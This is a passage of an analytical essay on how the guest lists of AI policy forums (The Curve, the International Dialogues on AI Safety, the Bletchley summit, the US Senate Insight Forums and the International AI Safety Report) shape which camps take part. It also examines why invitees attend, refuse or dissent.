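At the 2025 conference, attendees could place a pin on a board to show how big a deal they thought AI would be, on a scale of technological upheavals. The range from 8 to 9 covers the car, electricity and the internet, 9 is about the level of fire or agriculture, and 10 is comparable to the rise of the human species. In *The Curve Bends You*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recalls that most people chose 10 and only one pin was in the high 8s. He concludes that anyone aware enough to show up was aware of the situation.

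The person who set up the board had placed that one pin as an example, to show people that they could add their own, and later explained this in a comment on Mowshowitz's first account. This person had wrongly expected some attendees to answer lower. Since nobody who used the board put AI at the level of electricity or the internet, the case that the attendees were a skewed group looks even stronger than Mowshowitz made it. In his 2026 account, Mowshowitz still counts the example pin as a vote.

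This is limited evidence. A group of about 350 people placed only a few dozen pins, and nobody recorded who placed them or whether anyone placed two. Everyone could see the earlier pins, including the planted ones, before choosing. The question doesn't specify a date, so one person may have answered for 2030 and another for 2100. Kapoor, whose best-known work argues that AI is a normal technology, was at the conference, yet there was no real pin where one would expect his. Either he reads the scale differently or he didn't place a pin, and others with his views may have done the same.

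The board returned in October 2026. Mowshowitz counts at least five answers in the high 8s this time, and many more 9s. He says the average fell by 0.23 points, counting nothing above 10. That figure comes from an AI model's tally, which he corrected because it had included what were probably spare pins. He calls the fall "backsliding" because AI had advanced enormously in the meantime.

But the average could have fallen without anyone changing their mind. Mowshowitz also complains that The Curve now invites more "higher level" people, who in his view understand the situation less well. If these newcomers placed the lower pins, the average fell because different people were answering. Because the board is anonymous, it can't show which explanation is right. The organisers could fix this cheaply by giving each pin a code that its owner uses again the next year.

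### What guests saw in October 2026

*What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026) describes a mood that was friendly on the surface, with dread "bordering on panic" underneath. Mowshowitz found people in good spirits and in some ways full of hope, though he agrees that everyone was terrified. Both writers had attended before, and the organisers published Pariser's account in their newsletter.

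Pariser's and Mowshowitz's accounts of the policy debates agree more closely. One panel opened with a scenario in which AI agents set the research agenda by the end of 2027, and most people Pariser spoke to seemed to accept it. Mowshowitz heard people mainly discuss how to pace AI development if one wanted to. In a debate Pariser attended, one speaker wanted Congress to legislate the pace immediately, while the other preferred liability and insurance, with regulation as a last resort. They disagreed sharply about which policy to use, but neither argued for faster development.

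Some accelerationists may well have changed their minds since 2024, as events outside the meetings had moved many people, but fewer accelerationists may also have come. Mowshowitz describes three rather different guest lists. The first year brought together accelerationists and people worried about AI, the second people from San Francisco and Washington, and the third more senior people from both cities. Comparing the mood of the three meetings therefore gives little evidence of whether anyone learned anything at them. The entry criterion also did not produce identical forecasts. Mowshowitz was dismayed at how many people in 2026 still expected AI to turn out to be a "normal technology".

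Outsiders will find it hard to learn more because the 2026 conference ran by default under the Chatham House Rule, which lets guests repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it or where that person works. A reader can know that Perault was on the list and that someone argued for insurance, but not which side made which concession. It is also unclear why the list of 88 does not include Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser who has publicly disagreed with the safety movement. The institute's home page advertised him as a speaker for 2026, and the institute gives no reason for his absence on either page.

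### Scientists from two countries and one camp

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are a series of small meetings between senior scientists, mostly Chinese and Western. The non-profit Safe AI Forum convenes them. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists meetings in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in July 2025, each of which ended in a joint statement. As the title shows, the meetings start from the premise that AI poses extreme risks, so a scientist who rejects that premise has little reason to attend.

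Twenty-one people signed the Shanghai statement, according to Pandaily's *AI 'Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Urges Global AI Cooperation at WAIC 2025* (2025). The two most prominent are Geoffrey Hinton, who won the Turing Award and a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University. Both count as concerned because they had taken public positions on AI risk before the meeting. In May 2023, Hinton signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which called for making the prevention of extinction from AI a global priority. According to the participants' profiles in *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, both men had also signed the Dialogues' statements from Beijing and Venice, and Yao had signed the one from Oxford.

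The coding depends on the meeting. Yao's Oxford signature shows that he was concerned before Shanghai, but not what he believed before Oxford, so a coder with only these documents would have to mark him "unknown" for that first meeting. If he was undecided before Oxford, the Dialogues may have persuaded him. Bengio is simpler to code because he had signed the extinction statement earlier in the same year that he signed the Oxford statement, as recorded in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*.

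The coding excludes later signatures, but they help locate the coalition divide. In October 2025, Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell, another Oxford signatory, backed a call to prohibit superintelligence until it has strong public support and there is scientific consensus that it is safe, according to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. Leicht calls a statement with the same demand divisive and writes that it confirmed many observers' worst fears about the safety movement. The leading figures of the Dialogues are on the same side of a dispute that divides the guests at The Curve.

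The other 19 Shanghai signatories need the same check, and some may have quite different records. The most famous participants in a series are also the least likely to dissent. But the stated purpose and the repeated signatures both suggest that the Dialogues are a within-coalition forum with members from more than one country.

Agreement across that border matters because American and Chinese officials can each suspect that talk of AI risk is a trick to slow their own side down, and a joint text by scientists from both countries makes this harder to believe. The statements have also become more specific. At Oxford the scientists asked developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In Beijing they drew red lines that would, among other things, forbid systems that can copy or improve themselves without human approval. The Venice statement, published in Noema's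 *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, would require developers to demonstrate to their national authorities that their systems stay within such lines. The scientists may have learned a good deal from one another, but only about policy instruments. Weible expected this kind of learning inside a single coalition, and it doesn't show believers and doubters reconciling, because the scientists invited were already believers.

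The Singapore Consensus is broader and more technical. The Decoder's *100 experts call for more research into the control of AI systems* (2025) reports that more than 100 experts from eleven countries met in April 2025 to agree on research priorities for the safety of general-purpose AI. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) continues this work with chapters on assessing risk and building trustworthy systems. The same question applies to its contributors, since the number of experts and countries does not show how many had publicly doubted the danger before they took part.

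The Consensus is easier to sign than the Dialogues' statements because it is about priorities for technical research. A sceptic who thinks the risk of extinction from AI is nonsense can still want better ways to test whether software does what its makers intended, so her signature would be unsurprising and would not mean that she had changed her mind. She might object to the section on assessing the risk of losing control. An ethics scholar could object more fundamentally that technical research is the wrong priority when the problem is who owns the systems, and a list of technical research priorities has no obvious place for that view.

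### When a shared premise is worth having

Organisers and attendees of these meetings have sensible reasons for wanting common ground. The organisers of The Curve keep some sessions confidential so that speakers can go beyond their public positions, which is easier among people they trust. Leicht noticed that guests who disagreed about child safety seldom attacked one another unfairly, while politicians outside routinely did. Attendees also don't want to spend a weekend on first principles. Mowshowitz complained mainly that too many conversations in 2026 repeated those of earlier years.

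Trust and candour are good reasons to select participants for their conduct, but weaker reasons to select them for their beliefs, because a sceptic can keep a confidence as well as anyone. The Curve's criteria already include openness to learning, which covers most of what trust and candour require. Shared beliefs do help strangers warm to each other, but a forum that advertises a meeting of opposing camps should expect to work a little harder to build rapport.

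Only the argument about repetition supports choosing participants who share a belief, and it holds when the task takes that belief for granted. Scientists working out how one country could check that another is respecting a red line lose nothing by leaving out a colleague who rejects the idea of red lines, provided that nobody later cites their agreement as evidence that red lines are needed.

Inviting people who share a premise fails when the conclusion depends on the premise and the people who reject it can block the result. Leicht reports that much of the private talk at the 2025 Curve concerned a grand bargain in which safety advocates would get federal rules for the most advanced models and accelerationists would get a federal override of the state laws they dislike. He met few guests who would have turned it down. But he also hoped the bargain would unite the guests against "growing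 technosceptical forces", so the people most likely to oppose it were largely absent. Dean Ball, who sits on the host institute's advisory board, says openly in *The Future and Its Friends* (2025) that he wants accelerationists and safety advocates to become allies because he thinks radical technological change has so few other supporters. Choosing guests this way is reasonable for building a coalition, but it is a poor way to find out whether the rest of the country would accept the deal.

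A sceptic can also take part without attending the whole weekend. In 2025 Kapoor spent about three hours in a session with Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself. The other guests didn't have to attend. Pariser reports that the two agreed the coding tasks AI can do alone might quadruple in size within a year, but still disagreed about whether AI would soon be improving itself. Most panels don't identify a disagreement this clearly. Krishnan, then still at the White House, later asked for more conversations like this one.

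## Invitations by governments and international bodies

Official organisers rely less on personal contacts than private ones do. A government hosting a summit can easily identify other governments and the companies that build the largest AI models, and ask each to send someone. It can also reserve seats for sectors such as business, universities and campaign groups, or ask others to nominate guests. Unlike the hosts of The Curve and the International Dialogues on AI Safety, it usually has to defend its guest list to a parliament and the press.

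None of these methods selects people by their beliefs about AI, and a person's sector is often a poor guide to those beliefs. Guests at the US Senate's 2023 forums on AI included Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic; Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley; and Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A panel of these three would have one member each from business, academia and civil society, and all three would probably count as concerned about catastrophe. Other guests included Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz; Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology* with Sayash Kapoor; and Janet Haven of Data & Society, which studies the social effects of technology. A panel of these three would have the same balance of sectors, but probably none of them would count as concerned about catastrophe.

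Reserving seats by sector is a better way to get a range of views when people's jobs largely predict which views they will voice. A union president will nearly always talk about jobs and workplace surveillance, whatever she privately thinks of superintelligence, so if unions have a seat, someone will almost certainly raise present harms. It is much harder to predict what someone in a seat for "academia" or "civil society" will raise.

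The choice of subject also narrows the group, because organisers invite people whose expertise looks relevant to it. It then limits what those guests can usefully say, so a meeting with guests from every camp can still address only one camp's concerns.

### Bletchley Park and its successors

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. It wanted to consider the risks of AI, "especially at the frontier of development", meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and to discuss how countries could reduce them together. Matt Clifford, who helped lead the planning, announced about 100 places for ministers, heads of AI companies, academics and civil society.

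UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023), a British technology news report, says Clifford limited attendance because the venue was small and the government wanted a tightly focused meeting. Many start-ups and investors had asked to come, but he said he would limit companies to those "building the most powerful models". He denied that he was shutting others out and argued that these companies' systems most needed scrutiny.

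The UK government's official list, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), has 120 entries: 46 universities, research institutes and civil society groups; 40 companies and related bodies; 27 governments besides the host; and 7 multilateral organisations. Half of the industry bodies were headquartered in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). The organisers can't have applied Clifford's rule for companies very strictly, because the list includes Sony, the cybersecurity firm Darktrace and the trade association techUK.

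Just before the summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners called it a "missed opportunity" in an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. As Cantwell-Corn reports in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, they wrote that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI, and that it focused on remote existential risks while algorithms were already getting people fired or unfairly profiling them for loans. They also objected that the corporations building frontier systems were helping to shape the rules for those systems.

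The list supports part of this complaint. It includes no trade unions, although Britain's Trades Union Congress had helped to coordinate the letter and the main American and European union federations had signed it. Amnesty International, Liberty and Privacy International also signed the letter and are not on the list. But AI Now and Mozilla are on the list despite signing, as are the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, which also work on the harms AI does now. Groups concerned about catastrophic risk on the list include the Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy. AI ethics scholars were therefore included at Bletchley, though some of them thought the summit was about the wrong subject.

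People who doubted the risk of catastrophe also came. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day and wrote about it in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He recalls that Meta turned up "in force", with its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, and its president of global affairs, Nick Clegg. Martin sorts the guests into people who feared extinction, optimists, and a middle group, including himself, who saw separate and manageable security problems. He says fear of existential risk dominated some discussions but by no means all. This is one guest's account, and the official list is of limited help in checking it because it names only organisations, and an entry such as "University of Oxford" could stand for someone from any of the three groups.

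The government's reasons only partly explain these choices. The small venue explains why there were only about 100 places, but not why 40 industry bodies got in and no union did. The subject explains more. Companies trying to build future models are hard to leave out of a discussion about how to control them, while a union looks optional. A union would be much harder to leave out if the discussion were about whom AI harms today. But the summit was about more than future models. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) lists election disruption, the erosion of social trust and global inequality among the planned topics, and unions and human rights groups could have contributed to all of these.

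Other bodies, including the Royal Society and the British Academy, were due to host events before the summit, and the UK government (2023) published a summary of its engagement with people who were not on the guest list. A group can present its views at an earlier event, but that doesn't let it respond to the guests at the summit.

Twenty-eight governments signed the Bletchley Declaration. The UK government told Parliament that the summit had brought countries, companies, academics and civil society together to build a shared understanding of the risks, and presented the declaration as expressing their common goals. But the academics, companies and civil society groups did not sign it, so LeCun and Russell could disagree completely about extinction without affecting the text. Martin, who thinks the summit was well worth holding, describes a "very polite but fundamental disagreement" beneath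 the discussions. Bletchley was probably a cross-coalition forum, but the agreement it produced was among governments.

Later hosts changed the summits' subject and guest list at the same time. France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and organised it around public services, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* reports a consensus that this summit made more room for competing visions of AI. India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in 2026. In his foreword to the second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, ties AI safety to inclusion and to fair access to computing power and data. According to the Global Network Initiative, which brings together technology companies and civil society groups, the Indian government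 recognised some civil society events as official pre-summit events, including a day in New Delhi on AI safety in the Global South. This gave the events some official standing, but it was not an invitation to the summit itself. If participants at a later summit said less about catastrophe than those at Bletchley did, the new guest list and subject could explain the difference even if no one had become less worried.

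### The Senate's AI Insight Forums

Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, thought ordinary committee hearings were not enough to deal with AI, so he and three other senators, one Democrat and two Republicans, held nine closed sessions between September and December 2023. The four, known as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, said they wanted people who are "too often siloed from one another" to challenge each other's views. They sought this range of views mostly by mixing sectors, aiming to include in each session developers and users of AI, suppliers of hardware and software, academics, think tanks, unions and civil rights leaders.

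*2023's most pleasant surprise* (Lazzaro, 2023) puts the total at 165 guests, but the senators' list has 174 entries. Nine of the 31 people listed for the opening session seem to have been accompanying a colleague, such as Clegg with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, and excluding them gives 165. A few people came twice, so the number of individuals is slightly smaller.

Miller (2023) kept a running count of guests in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, published by the news site Tech Policy Press. Of the 108 guests at the first six sessions, 44 came from industry (41%), nearly 40 from civil society (about 37%) and 14 from academia (13%). Her broad civil society category includes the conservative Heritage Foundation, the progressive Center for American Progress, civil rights groups and unions. Unions supplied 13 of the 127 guests at the first seven sessions.

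The mix of guests varied widely between sessions. About 60% of the guests at the opening session were well-known figures from big technology companies. The official list for that session also includes the president of the main American union federation, the head of a civil rights coalition and Deborah Raji, a researcher at Berkeley, although Lazzaro writes that only technology executives were invited. Five of the 15 guests at the session on the workforce were from unions. The session on national security had 21 guests, mostly from technology and defence, and included only two civil liberties groups and one union.

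Judging by participants' public positions, all four camps did meet at the session on innovation. Marc Andreessen, an accelerationist, had recently published a manifesto denouncing efforts to regulate technology (Axios 2023). Max Tegmark, one of the concerned, was president of the Future of Life Institute, which had called for a pause in training the most powerful models. Alondra Nelson, an AI ethics scholar, had led work on the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which concerns present harms. Aidan Gomez, an industry sceptic and head of the AI company Cohere, had told Axios that existential risks are gripping but draw attention away from "real tangible risks".

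According to the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, everyone at that session agreed that the federal government should spend much more on AI research, rising to at least $32 billion a year by 2026. This agreement spanned coalitions, but it was easy to reach because more public money for research could suit a chip maker, a professor of ethics and a safety researcher alike. Agreeing on regulation was harder. Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Miller that the tension over it was "very visible in the room", though it didn't seem completely insurmountable.

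The session on doomsday scenarios had the sharpest disagreement about catastrophe. Schumer asked each of the 17 guests to give, in thirty seconds or less, their "p(doom)", the probability that AI ends in disaster, and their "p(hope)". Bourgon's estimate of doom was in double digits, while several others said zero. Going by their jobs, seven guests came from companies and investment firms, five from universities and five from non-profits, counting a union institute as a non-profit. The non-profit guests included both Bourgon, who considers the risk unacceptably high, and Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, who compared it with hypothetical risks such as a particle accelerator creating a black hole. The senators got a mix of beliefs here because they invited people from the same sector who disagreed.

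Russell told Miller that the people who answered zero were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in the matter, and he was a little surprised that the senators had invited them. His suspicion may be justified, but leaving them out would have reduced disagreement as well as self-interest, because hardly anyone else at the session on catastrophe would have said that the risk was negligible. The senators' published summary records that participants "varied substantially" in how much they worried, which is more informative than a joint statement from half the room would have been.

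Other likely opponents attended different sessions. Narayanan attended the one on high-impact uses of AI, such as lending, hiring and policing, with Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face and Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms. They argued with representatives of banks, software companies and the facial recognition firm Clearview AI. Narayanan mainly argued that some AI products don't work for anyone. Five weeks later, Russell and Yoshua Bengio discussed catastrophe with a different group at the session on doomsday. Narayanan might have been their most useful critic, since he had no AI company to defend. The session on national security was held the same day as theirs, but none of the well-known scientists who warn of catastrophe attended it.

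Dividing the series by topic was sensible, because 165 people are too many for one discussion, but it also sorted guests by what they already thought was important. AI ethics scholars mostly went to sessions about present harms, and people worried about doomsday scenarios mostly went to the one session on that topic. A series can therefore include every camp even if most of its sessions include only some of them.

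Even guests in the same room had little time to persuade each other. The session on high-impact uses gave 16 people two hours, which would have been seven and a half minutes each if they had shared the time equally. Several people who were there told Miller that Clearview's chief executive got a notable amount of it. Dominique Harrison, who works on racial equity in technology, said she didn't have time to speak again about biased lending.

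Schumer also carried agreement from one session into the next. At the opening session he asked whether the government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and everyone raised a hand. He began the innovation session by telling the new guests about this. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University professor who attended, thought the vote had established a baseline, leaving the questions of what to regulate and how. But on the official lists only one person attended both sessions, so the others, including Andreessen, were starting from a vote they had not taken part in. A show of hands on such a broad question proves little anyway, since a person who wants a licence for every large model and a person who wants one narrow law on fake election videos could both raise a hand.

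The four senators published their policy recommendations, or "roadmap", in May 2024, and no guest had to sign it. Friends of the Earth's *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat*, a rival report, called the forums opaque and objected to the access they gave Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others. Axios (2024) names seven of the groups behind the report, including AI Now and Accountable Tech. None of the seven is on the official guest list. Kak and Myers West, who lead AI Now, called the forums a "stalling tactic" and the process "industry-dominated".

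Industry dominated the opening session and the one on national security by headcount, but it had well under half the seats across the first six sessions. The critics may have meant influence, since companies can lobby senators before and after a forum in ways that a small non-profit can't afford. The official list shows only who attended, so it doesn't show whether the senators overlooked AI Now or AI Now turned them down. Some participants also criticized holding the forums behind closed doors, according to Tech Policy Press.

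### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a regular scientific report on general-purpose AI. Bengio, one of the best-known scientists warning of catastrophe, chairs it, so the report is a good test of whether official bodies hear only one side. If they do, known critics of claims about catastrophe should be missing from the 2026 edition.

Governments choose only some of the contributors to the International AI Safety Report. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated one member of its advisory panel, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The United States, home to many of the leading AI companies, is not among the 29. Some governments chose senior public scientists. Canada nominated its Chief Science Advisor, and Australia nominated Liming Zhu, a research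 director at its national science agency, according to *International AI safety report 2026* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025).

The UK government's notice about the panel, *International AI Safety Report*, adds that members will share and promote the findings in their own countries. A scientist who expected to reject the findings might not want that job. But the panel had limited power, since its members gave only technical feedback. Bengio and a team of more than 30 writers decided the content. Bengio and colleagues describe this team as diverse and independent, but their account of the process gives no rule for choosing its members.

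The report's contributors include critics of claims about catastrophic risk. Kapoor is one of the writers, and Narayanan is one of the 24 senior advisers who reviewed the draft. The other advisers include Nelson; Daron Acemoglu, an economist who doubts that AI will soon bring large gains in productivity; and Gaël Varoquaux, a French computer scientist who has criticised the pursuit of ever larger models. Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, who all count as concerned, are also advisers.

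The evidence better supports a weaker version of the claim. Several writers work for organisations that focus on extreme risks, such as Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Employers are an imperfect guide to beliefs, but Kapoor's published scepticism looks unusual on this team. No prominent accelerationist is among the writers or senior advisers. Meta and Hugging Face reviewed the draft, so critics in industry had a chance to comment, but the writers decided which comments to accept.

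The presence of critics also doesn't mean that they endorse the text. Bengio and colleagues state that the report doesn't necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor, and the report makes no specific policy recommendations. Narayanan can advise on it without agreeing that losing control of AI is likely. These terms make it easier for opponents to take part, but they also mean that being listed as a contributor doesn't show agreement. Narayanan and Russell could both accept the summary's statement on AI progress while expecting very different outcomes, because it holds that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its present rate, or accelerate dramatically.

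The report's scope has narrowed since the first edition. The 2025 report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm. The 2026 report concentrates on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, although it keeps chapters on jobs and human autonomy. Bengio explains that careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that the narrower scope complements the work of others. This division of labour is reasonable, but it leaves experts on discrimination with less to contribute. Nelson, for example, is still an adviser, but the report now gives much less space to the harms she is best known for working on.

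Bengio and colleagues point to the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI as a body that can cover these broader concerns. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025. The Secretary-General holds an open call for candidates and recommends 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. Members serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. The Assembly's resolution asks for expertise in AI and related fields and for balance by region and gender, but sets no requirement about beliefs. The limit of two prevents any one country or company from dominating the panel, but a coalition could still do so. The open call lets people apply even if their own governments would never nominate them. If the UN panel attracts mostly AI ethics scholars while Bengio's report attracts mostly the concerned, the two groups will again be separated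 by topic, as they were in the Senate.

### The forums compared

The table shows the four camps' participation in the private and official forums discussed so far. "Scarce" means that a few members of a camp attended or contributed.

| Forum | Who chose | Stated criterion | Camps present | Camps absent or scarce | Recorded cause of absence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Curve | The host institute, with referrals and applications | Expects AI to be transformative; excellence; active work on AI; openness to learning | The concerned, accelerationists | AI ethics scholars and industry sceptics who expect AI to matter little | The entry criterion |
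| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Safe AI Forum | Senior scientists working to reduce extreme risks | The concerned | Probably the other three | None, though the premise is likely to deter them |
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | UK government | Ministers, builders of the most powerful models, academics, civil society | The concerned, AI ethics scholars, industry sceptics | Accelerationists | Limited space and the rule for companies, which kept out many investors and start-ups |
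| Senate forums, 2023 | Four senators | A mix of sectors and perspectives | All four, but seldom in one session | None across the series, though AI Now and its allies had no seat | None |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Governments for the panel; no published rule for writers | Expertise and diverse perspectives | The concerned, AI ethics scholars, academic critics | Accelerationists; industry sceptics scarce | None |
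| UN scientific panel | Secretary-General, then the General Assembly | Expertise; balance by region and gender; at most two per nationality or affiliation | Depends on the 40 members | Depends on the 40 members | Not applicable |

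## Why invited people refuse, leave or decline to sign

In history A, the organisers invited 50 people from outside the concerned camp and six came. Each of the other 44 decided, perhaps in the few seconds it takes to delete an email, that going wasn't worth it. A simple inequality describes that decision. Someone who expects to disagree with most of the room will attend if

pV + R > C + L

On the left, p is the chance that her presence changes the outcome, V is how much she values that change, and R is the access or standing she personally gains. On the right, C is the time she spends and the standing she loses with her own side, and L is the legitimacy she gives to a result she opposes.

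Nobody can measure these quantities, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an AI ethics scholar is invited to a meeting that will publish a statement on AI risk. Getting the statement to cover present harms would be worth 100 to her, and she thinks she has a 5% chance of managing it. She puts R at 5, C at 4 and L at 10. The left side comes to 10 and the right side to 14, so she refuses. If the organisers let her help write the draft, and this raises her chance to 15%, the left side becomes 20 and she accepts. She would also accept if they promised to print her objections next to the statement and this cut L to 2, because the right side would fall to 6. A nicer hotel might raise R, but R would have to rise above 9 to change her decision on its own.

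Refusing can also have a benefit, since a public boycott sometimes gets more attention than a speech. The simplest way to include this benefit is to add it to C, because anyone who attends gives up the chance to boycott.

### What matters most to different invitees

For an ethics scholar invited to a forum on catastrophic risk, L is probably the largest term. Many critics believe that talk of extinction draws attention and money away from the harm AI does now. A scholar who believes this will think that a prestigious meeting about extinction does damage just by taking place, and that her presence would make it look more balanced than it is.

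Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct this "distraction argument" from interviews and opinion pieces, and find its causal claims weak. For example, investment in generative AI did grow rapidly while people were talking about extinction, but Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT attracted the money and the resulting boom made people worry. If they are right, ethics scholars overestimate L. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, so critics may distrust the paper's conclusion. An invitee still acts on her own estimate of L, even if it is wrong.

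The advertised subject also affects L. AlgorithmWatch, a civil society group, says in its position paper that it takes long-term risks seriously but objects to the outsized attention superintelligence gets while existing models already need governing (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025). A group with that view could reasonably turn down a meeting on superintelligence and accept one on today's most capable models, even if the same people were going to both.

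An ethics scholar may also have to defend her attendance to peers who distrust the safety movement. Bristow and colleagues report that some critics trace the movement's concerns to an ideology rooted in eugenics.

For an accelerationist, pV probably matters most. He is fairly happy with the way things are going, so he loses nothing if a forum ends without agreement and has little reason to help it reach one. He has a reason to attend if the forum could lead to restraints that he might block. This could explain why Marc Andreessen went to the Senate's session on innovation, since senators can write laws. A joint statement by twenty scientists restricts nobody, so he gains much less by stopping it. R is also small for an investor who can already get a meeting with a senator.

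Scientists who work for a company have to think about how their employer will react, and this is probably their main consideration. When Geoffrey Hinton announced in 2023 that he was leaving Google, he said it was mainly so that he could criticise the company freely, according to Swoboda and colleagues. Most scientists can't afford to leave their jobs. Those who are more worried than their employers take a risk by saying so at a public forum, while those who doubt the danger may hold opinions that suit the company. Companies also choose whom they send, so a delegation from an AI company may show less disagreement than there is among its staff.

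### The case for refusing

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young examined the case for refusing in a 2001 essay, which appeared in Portuguese as *Desafios ativistas à democracia deliberativa* (Young 2014). The essay is an argument between two invented characters, a deliberative democrat and an activist. The democrat thinks people in a political conflict should reason together until they find a policy everyone can accept. The activist suspects that such discussions favour whoever is already powerful, and would rather protest outside.

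The activist first objects that powerful people often deliberate behind closed doors and choose who comes in. The deliberative democrat can easily answer this objection because she agrees with it. She wants meetings to be public and inclusive, and might protest outside with him until they are.

He then argues that letting people in isn't enough. When Oregon consulted the public about health care for people on low incomes, most participants were white, middle-class and healthy. Before the World Trade Organization met in Seattle in 1999, officials hastily arranged a meeting for campaign groups. Some who went found that the agenda was already settled and spent most of their time listening to speeches by powerful people. The activist says that critics who take part in events like these lend them a legitimacy they don't deserve, and stop speaking for the people who are still excluded. This is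 the L in the inequality. The deliberative democrat replies that critics should take part and persuade the organisers to do better, since protest alone doesn't build better institutions.

The activist's third objection, that a forum may have no power over the things he wants to change, is harder to answer. Young imagines a county welfare department that sets up an advisory council with real influence and invites an anti-poverty group to join. The council can decide where to put a welfare office and how best to run help with childcare, but not how many offices there will be or who is eligible for the help. The group turns down its seats and lobbies the state legislature, which can change these things. The deliberative democrat thinks this is counterproductive, because somebody has to administer the law and might as well do it fairly. But Young thinks that people who rely on deliberation in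 unequal societies have no satisfactory answer to this objection.

An ethics scholar could be in the anti-poverty group's position at a forum on how to test models for signs that they might escape control. If her main concern is that a few companies own the models, p is close to zero even if she speaks well, the chair is fair, the other guests listen carefully and she improves the tests.

Abeba Birhane, who leads the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, makes a related complaint about token participation. In *AI for Good [Appearance?]* (2025), she counted 82 main-stage speakers at that year's AI for Good Global Summit, a United Nations event in Geneva. Of these, 37 came from industry, five from universities and three from civil society organisations. She argues that an event like this lets the industry define what "good" means and launder its accountability. Three civil society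 speakers can do little about that, but their presence makes it easier for organisers to say they heard from everyone.

Some objections come from people who broadly like deliberation. For *Activists' Views of Deliberation*, Levine and Nierras (2007) held group discussions with more than 60 people from at least 14 countries and recorded over 20 objections. A participant from South Africa said that government representatives usually hijacked a body meant to bring together unions, business and the state. Another compared a Brazilian city's public budgeting to a party where citizens get into the house but have to stay in the hallway. Levine and Nierras chose activists interested in democratic procedures, and almost all of them called themselves advocates of deliberation, at least tentatively, so activists without that interest would probably have been harsher.

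### The case for going and disagreeing

Young considered both approaches necessary and didn't think the activist had won the argument. The approaches are hard to practise at the same time, and *Group Difference and Institutional Accommodation* (Drake, 2007) quotes her advice to "affirm them both while recognizing the tension between them". This is sensible, but it is too general to settle how anyone should answer a particular invitation.

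Fung (2005), in *Deliberation Before the Revolution*, bases more practical advice on the ethics of civil disobedience. Someone who believes in deliberation should tolerate a fair amount of imperfection. She should assume that the other participants are acting in good faith until they prove otherwise, and try persuasion before pressure. If persuasion fails, she should apply pressure in proportion to how badly the others have behaved. When some groups are underrepresented because they lack time or money, she might help them take part. When participants claim to be open to argument but refuse to consider certain positions, she might publish what happened in a closed meeting or call the press.

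By this standard, refusing an invitation outright is usually premature, and walking out after a fair trial is often justified. But a small organisation that follows Fung's advice has to commit staff time to the forum for months, and it is listed as a participant throughout.

Deborah Raji, who studies AI accountability at Berkeley, attended the first of the Senate's AI Insight Forums after publicly criticising its guest list. In a post on 31 August 2023, shortly before the forum, she complained that the list severely underrepresented academics and civil society, and predicted that many of the chief executives would be "talking heads" for their communications teams. The Daily Beast's *Congress Is Blowing It When It Comes to AI Regulation* quotes her post. It also quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who called the situation disappointing but went to the second forum.

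The press mostly reported that everyone at the first forum had agreed on the need for regulation, and gave a lot of space to Elon Musk's warning of "civilizational risks". Raji then spoke to Ryan-Mosely of *MIT Technology Review* to correct what she saw as misconceptions about the meeting, and described where the guests had differed. She could do this only because she had attended. If all the critics of a closed meeting stay away, they can object to the guest list but can't contradict the hosts' account of what the guests said.

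Speaking up afterwards reduced L for Raji but didn't eliminate it. When Chuck Schumer cited the first forum's show of hands to the guests at the second, he was presumably counting hers. She may have been happy about that, since she wants regulation. Someone who opposed regulation would have had more reason to regret raising a hand.

### Four documented cases

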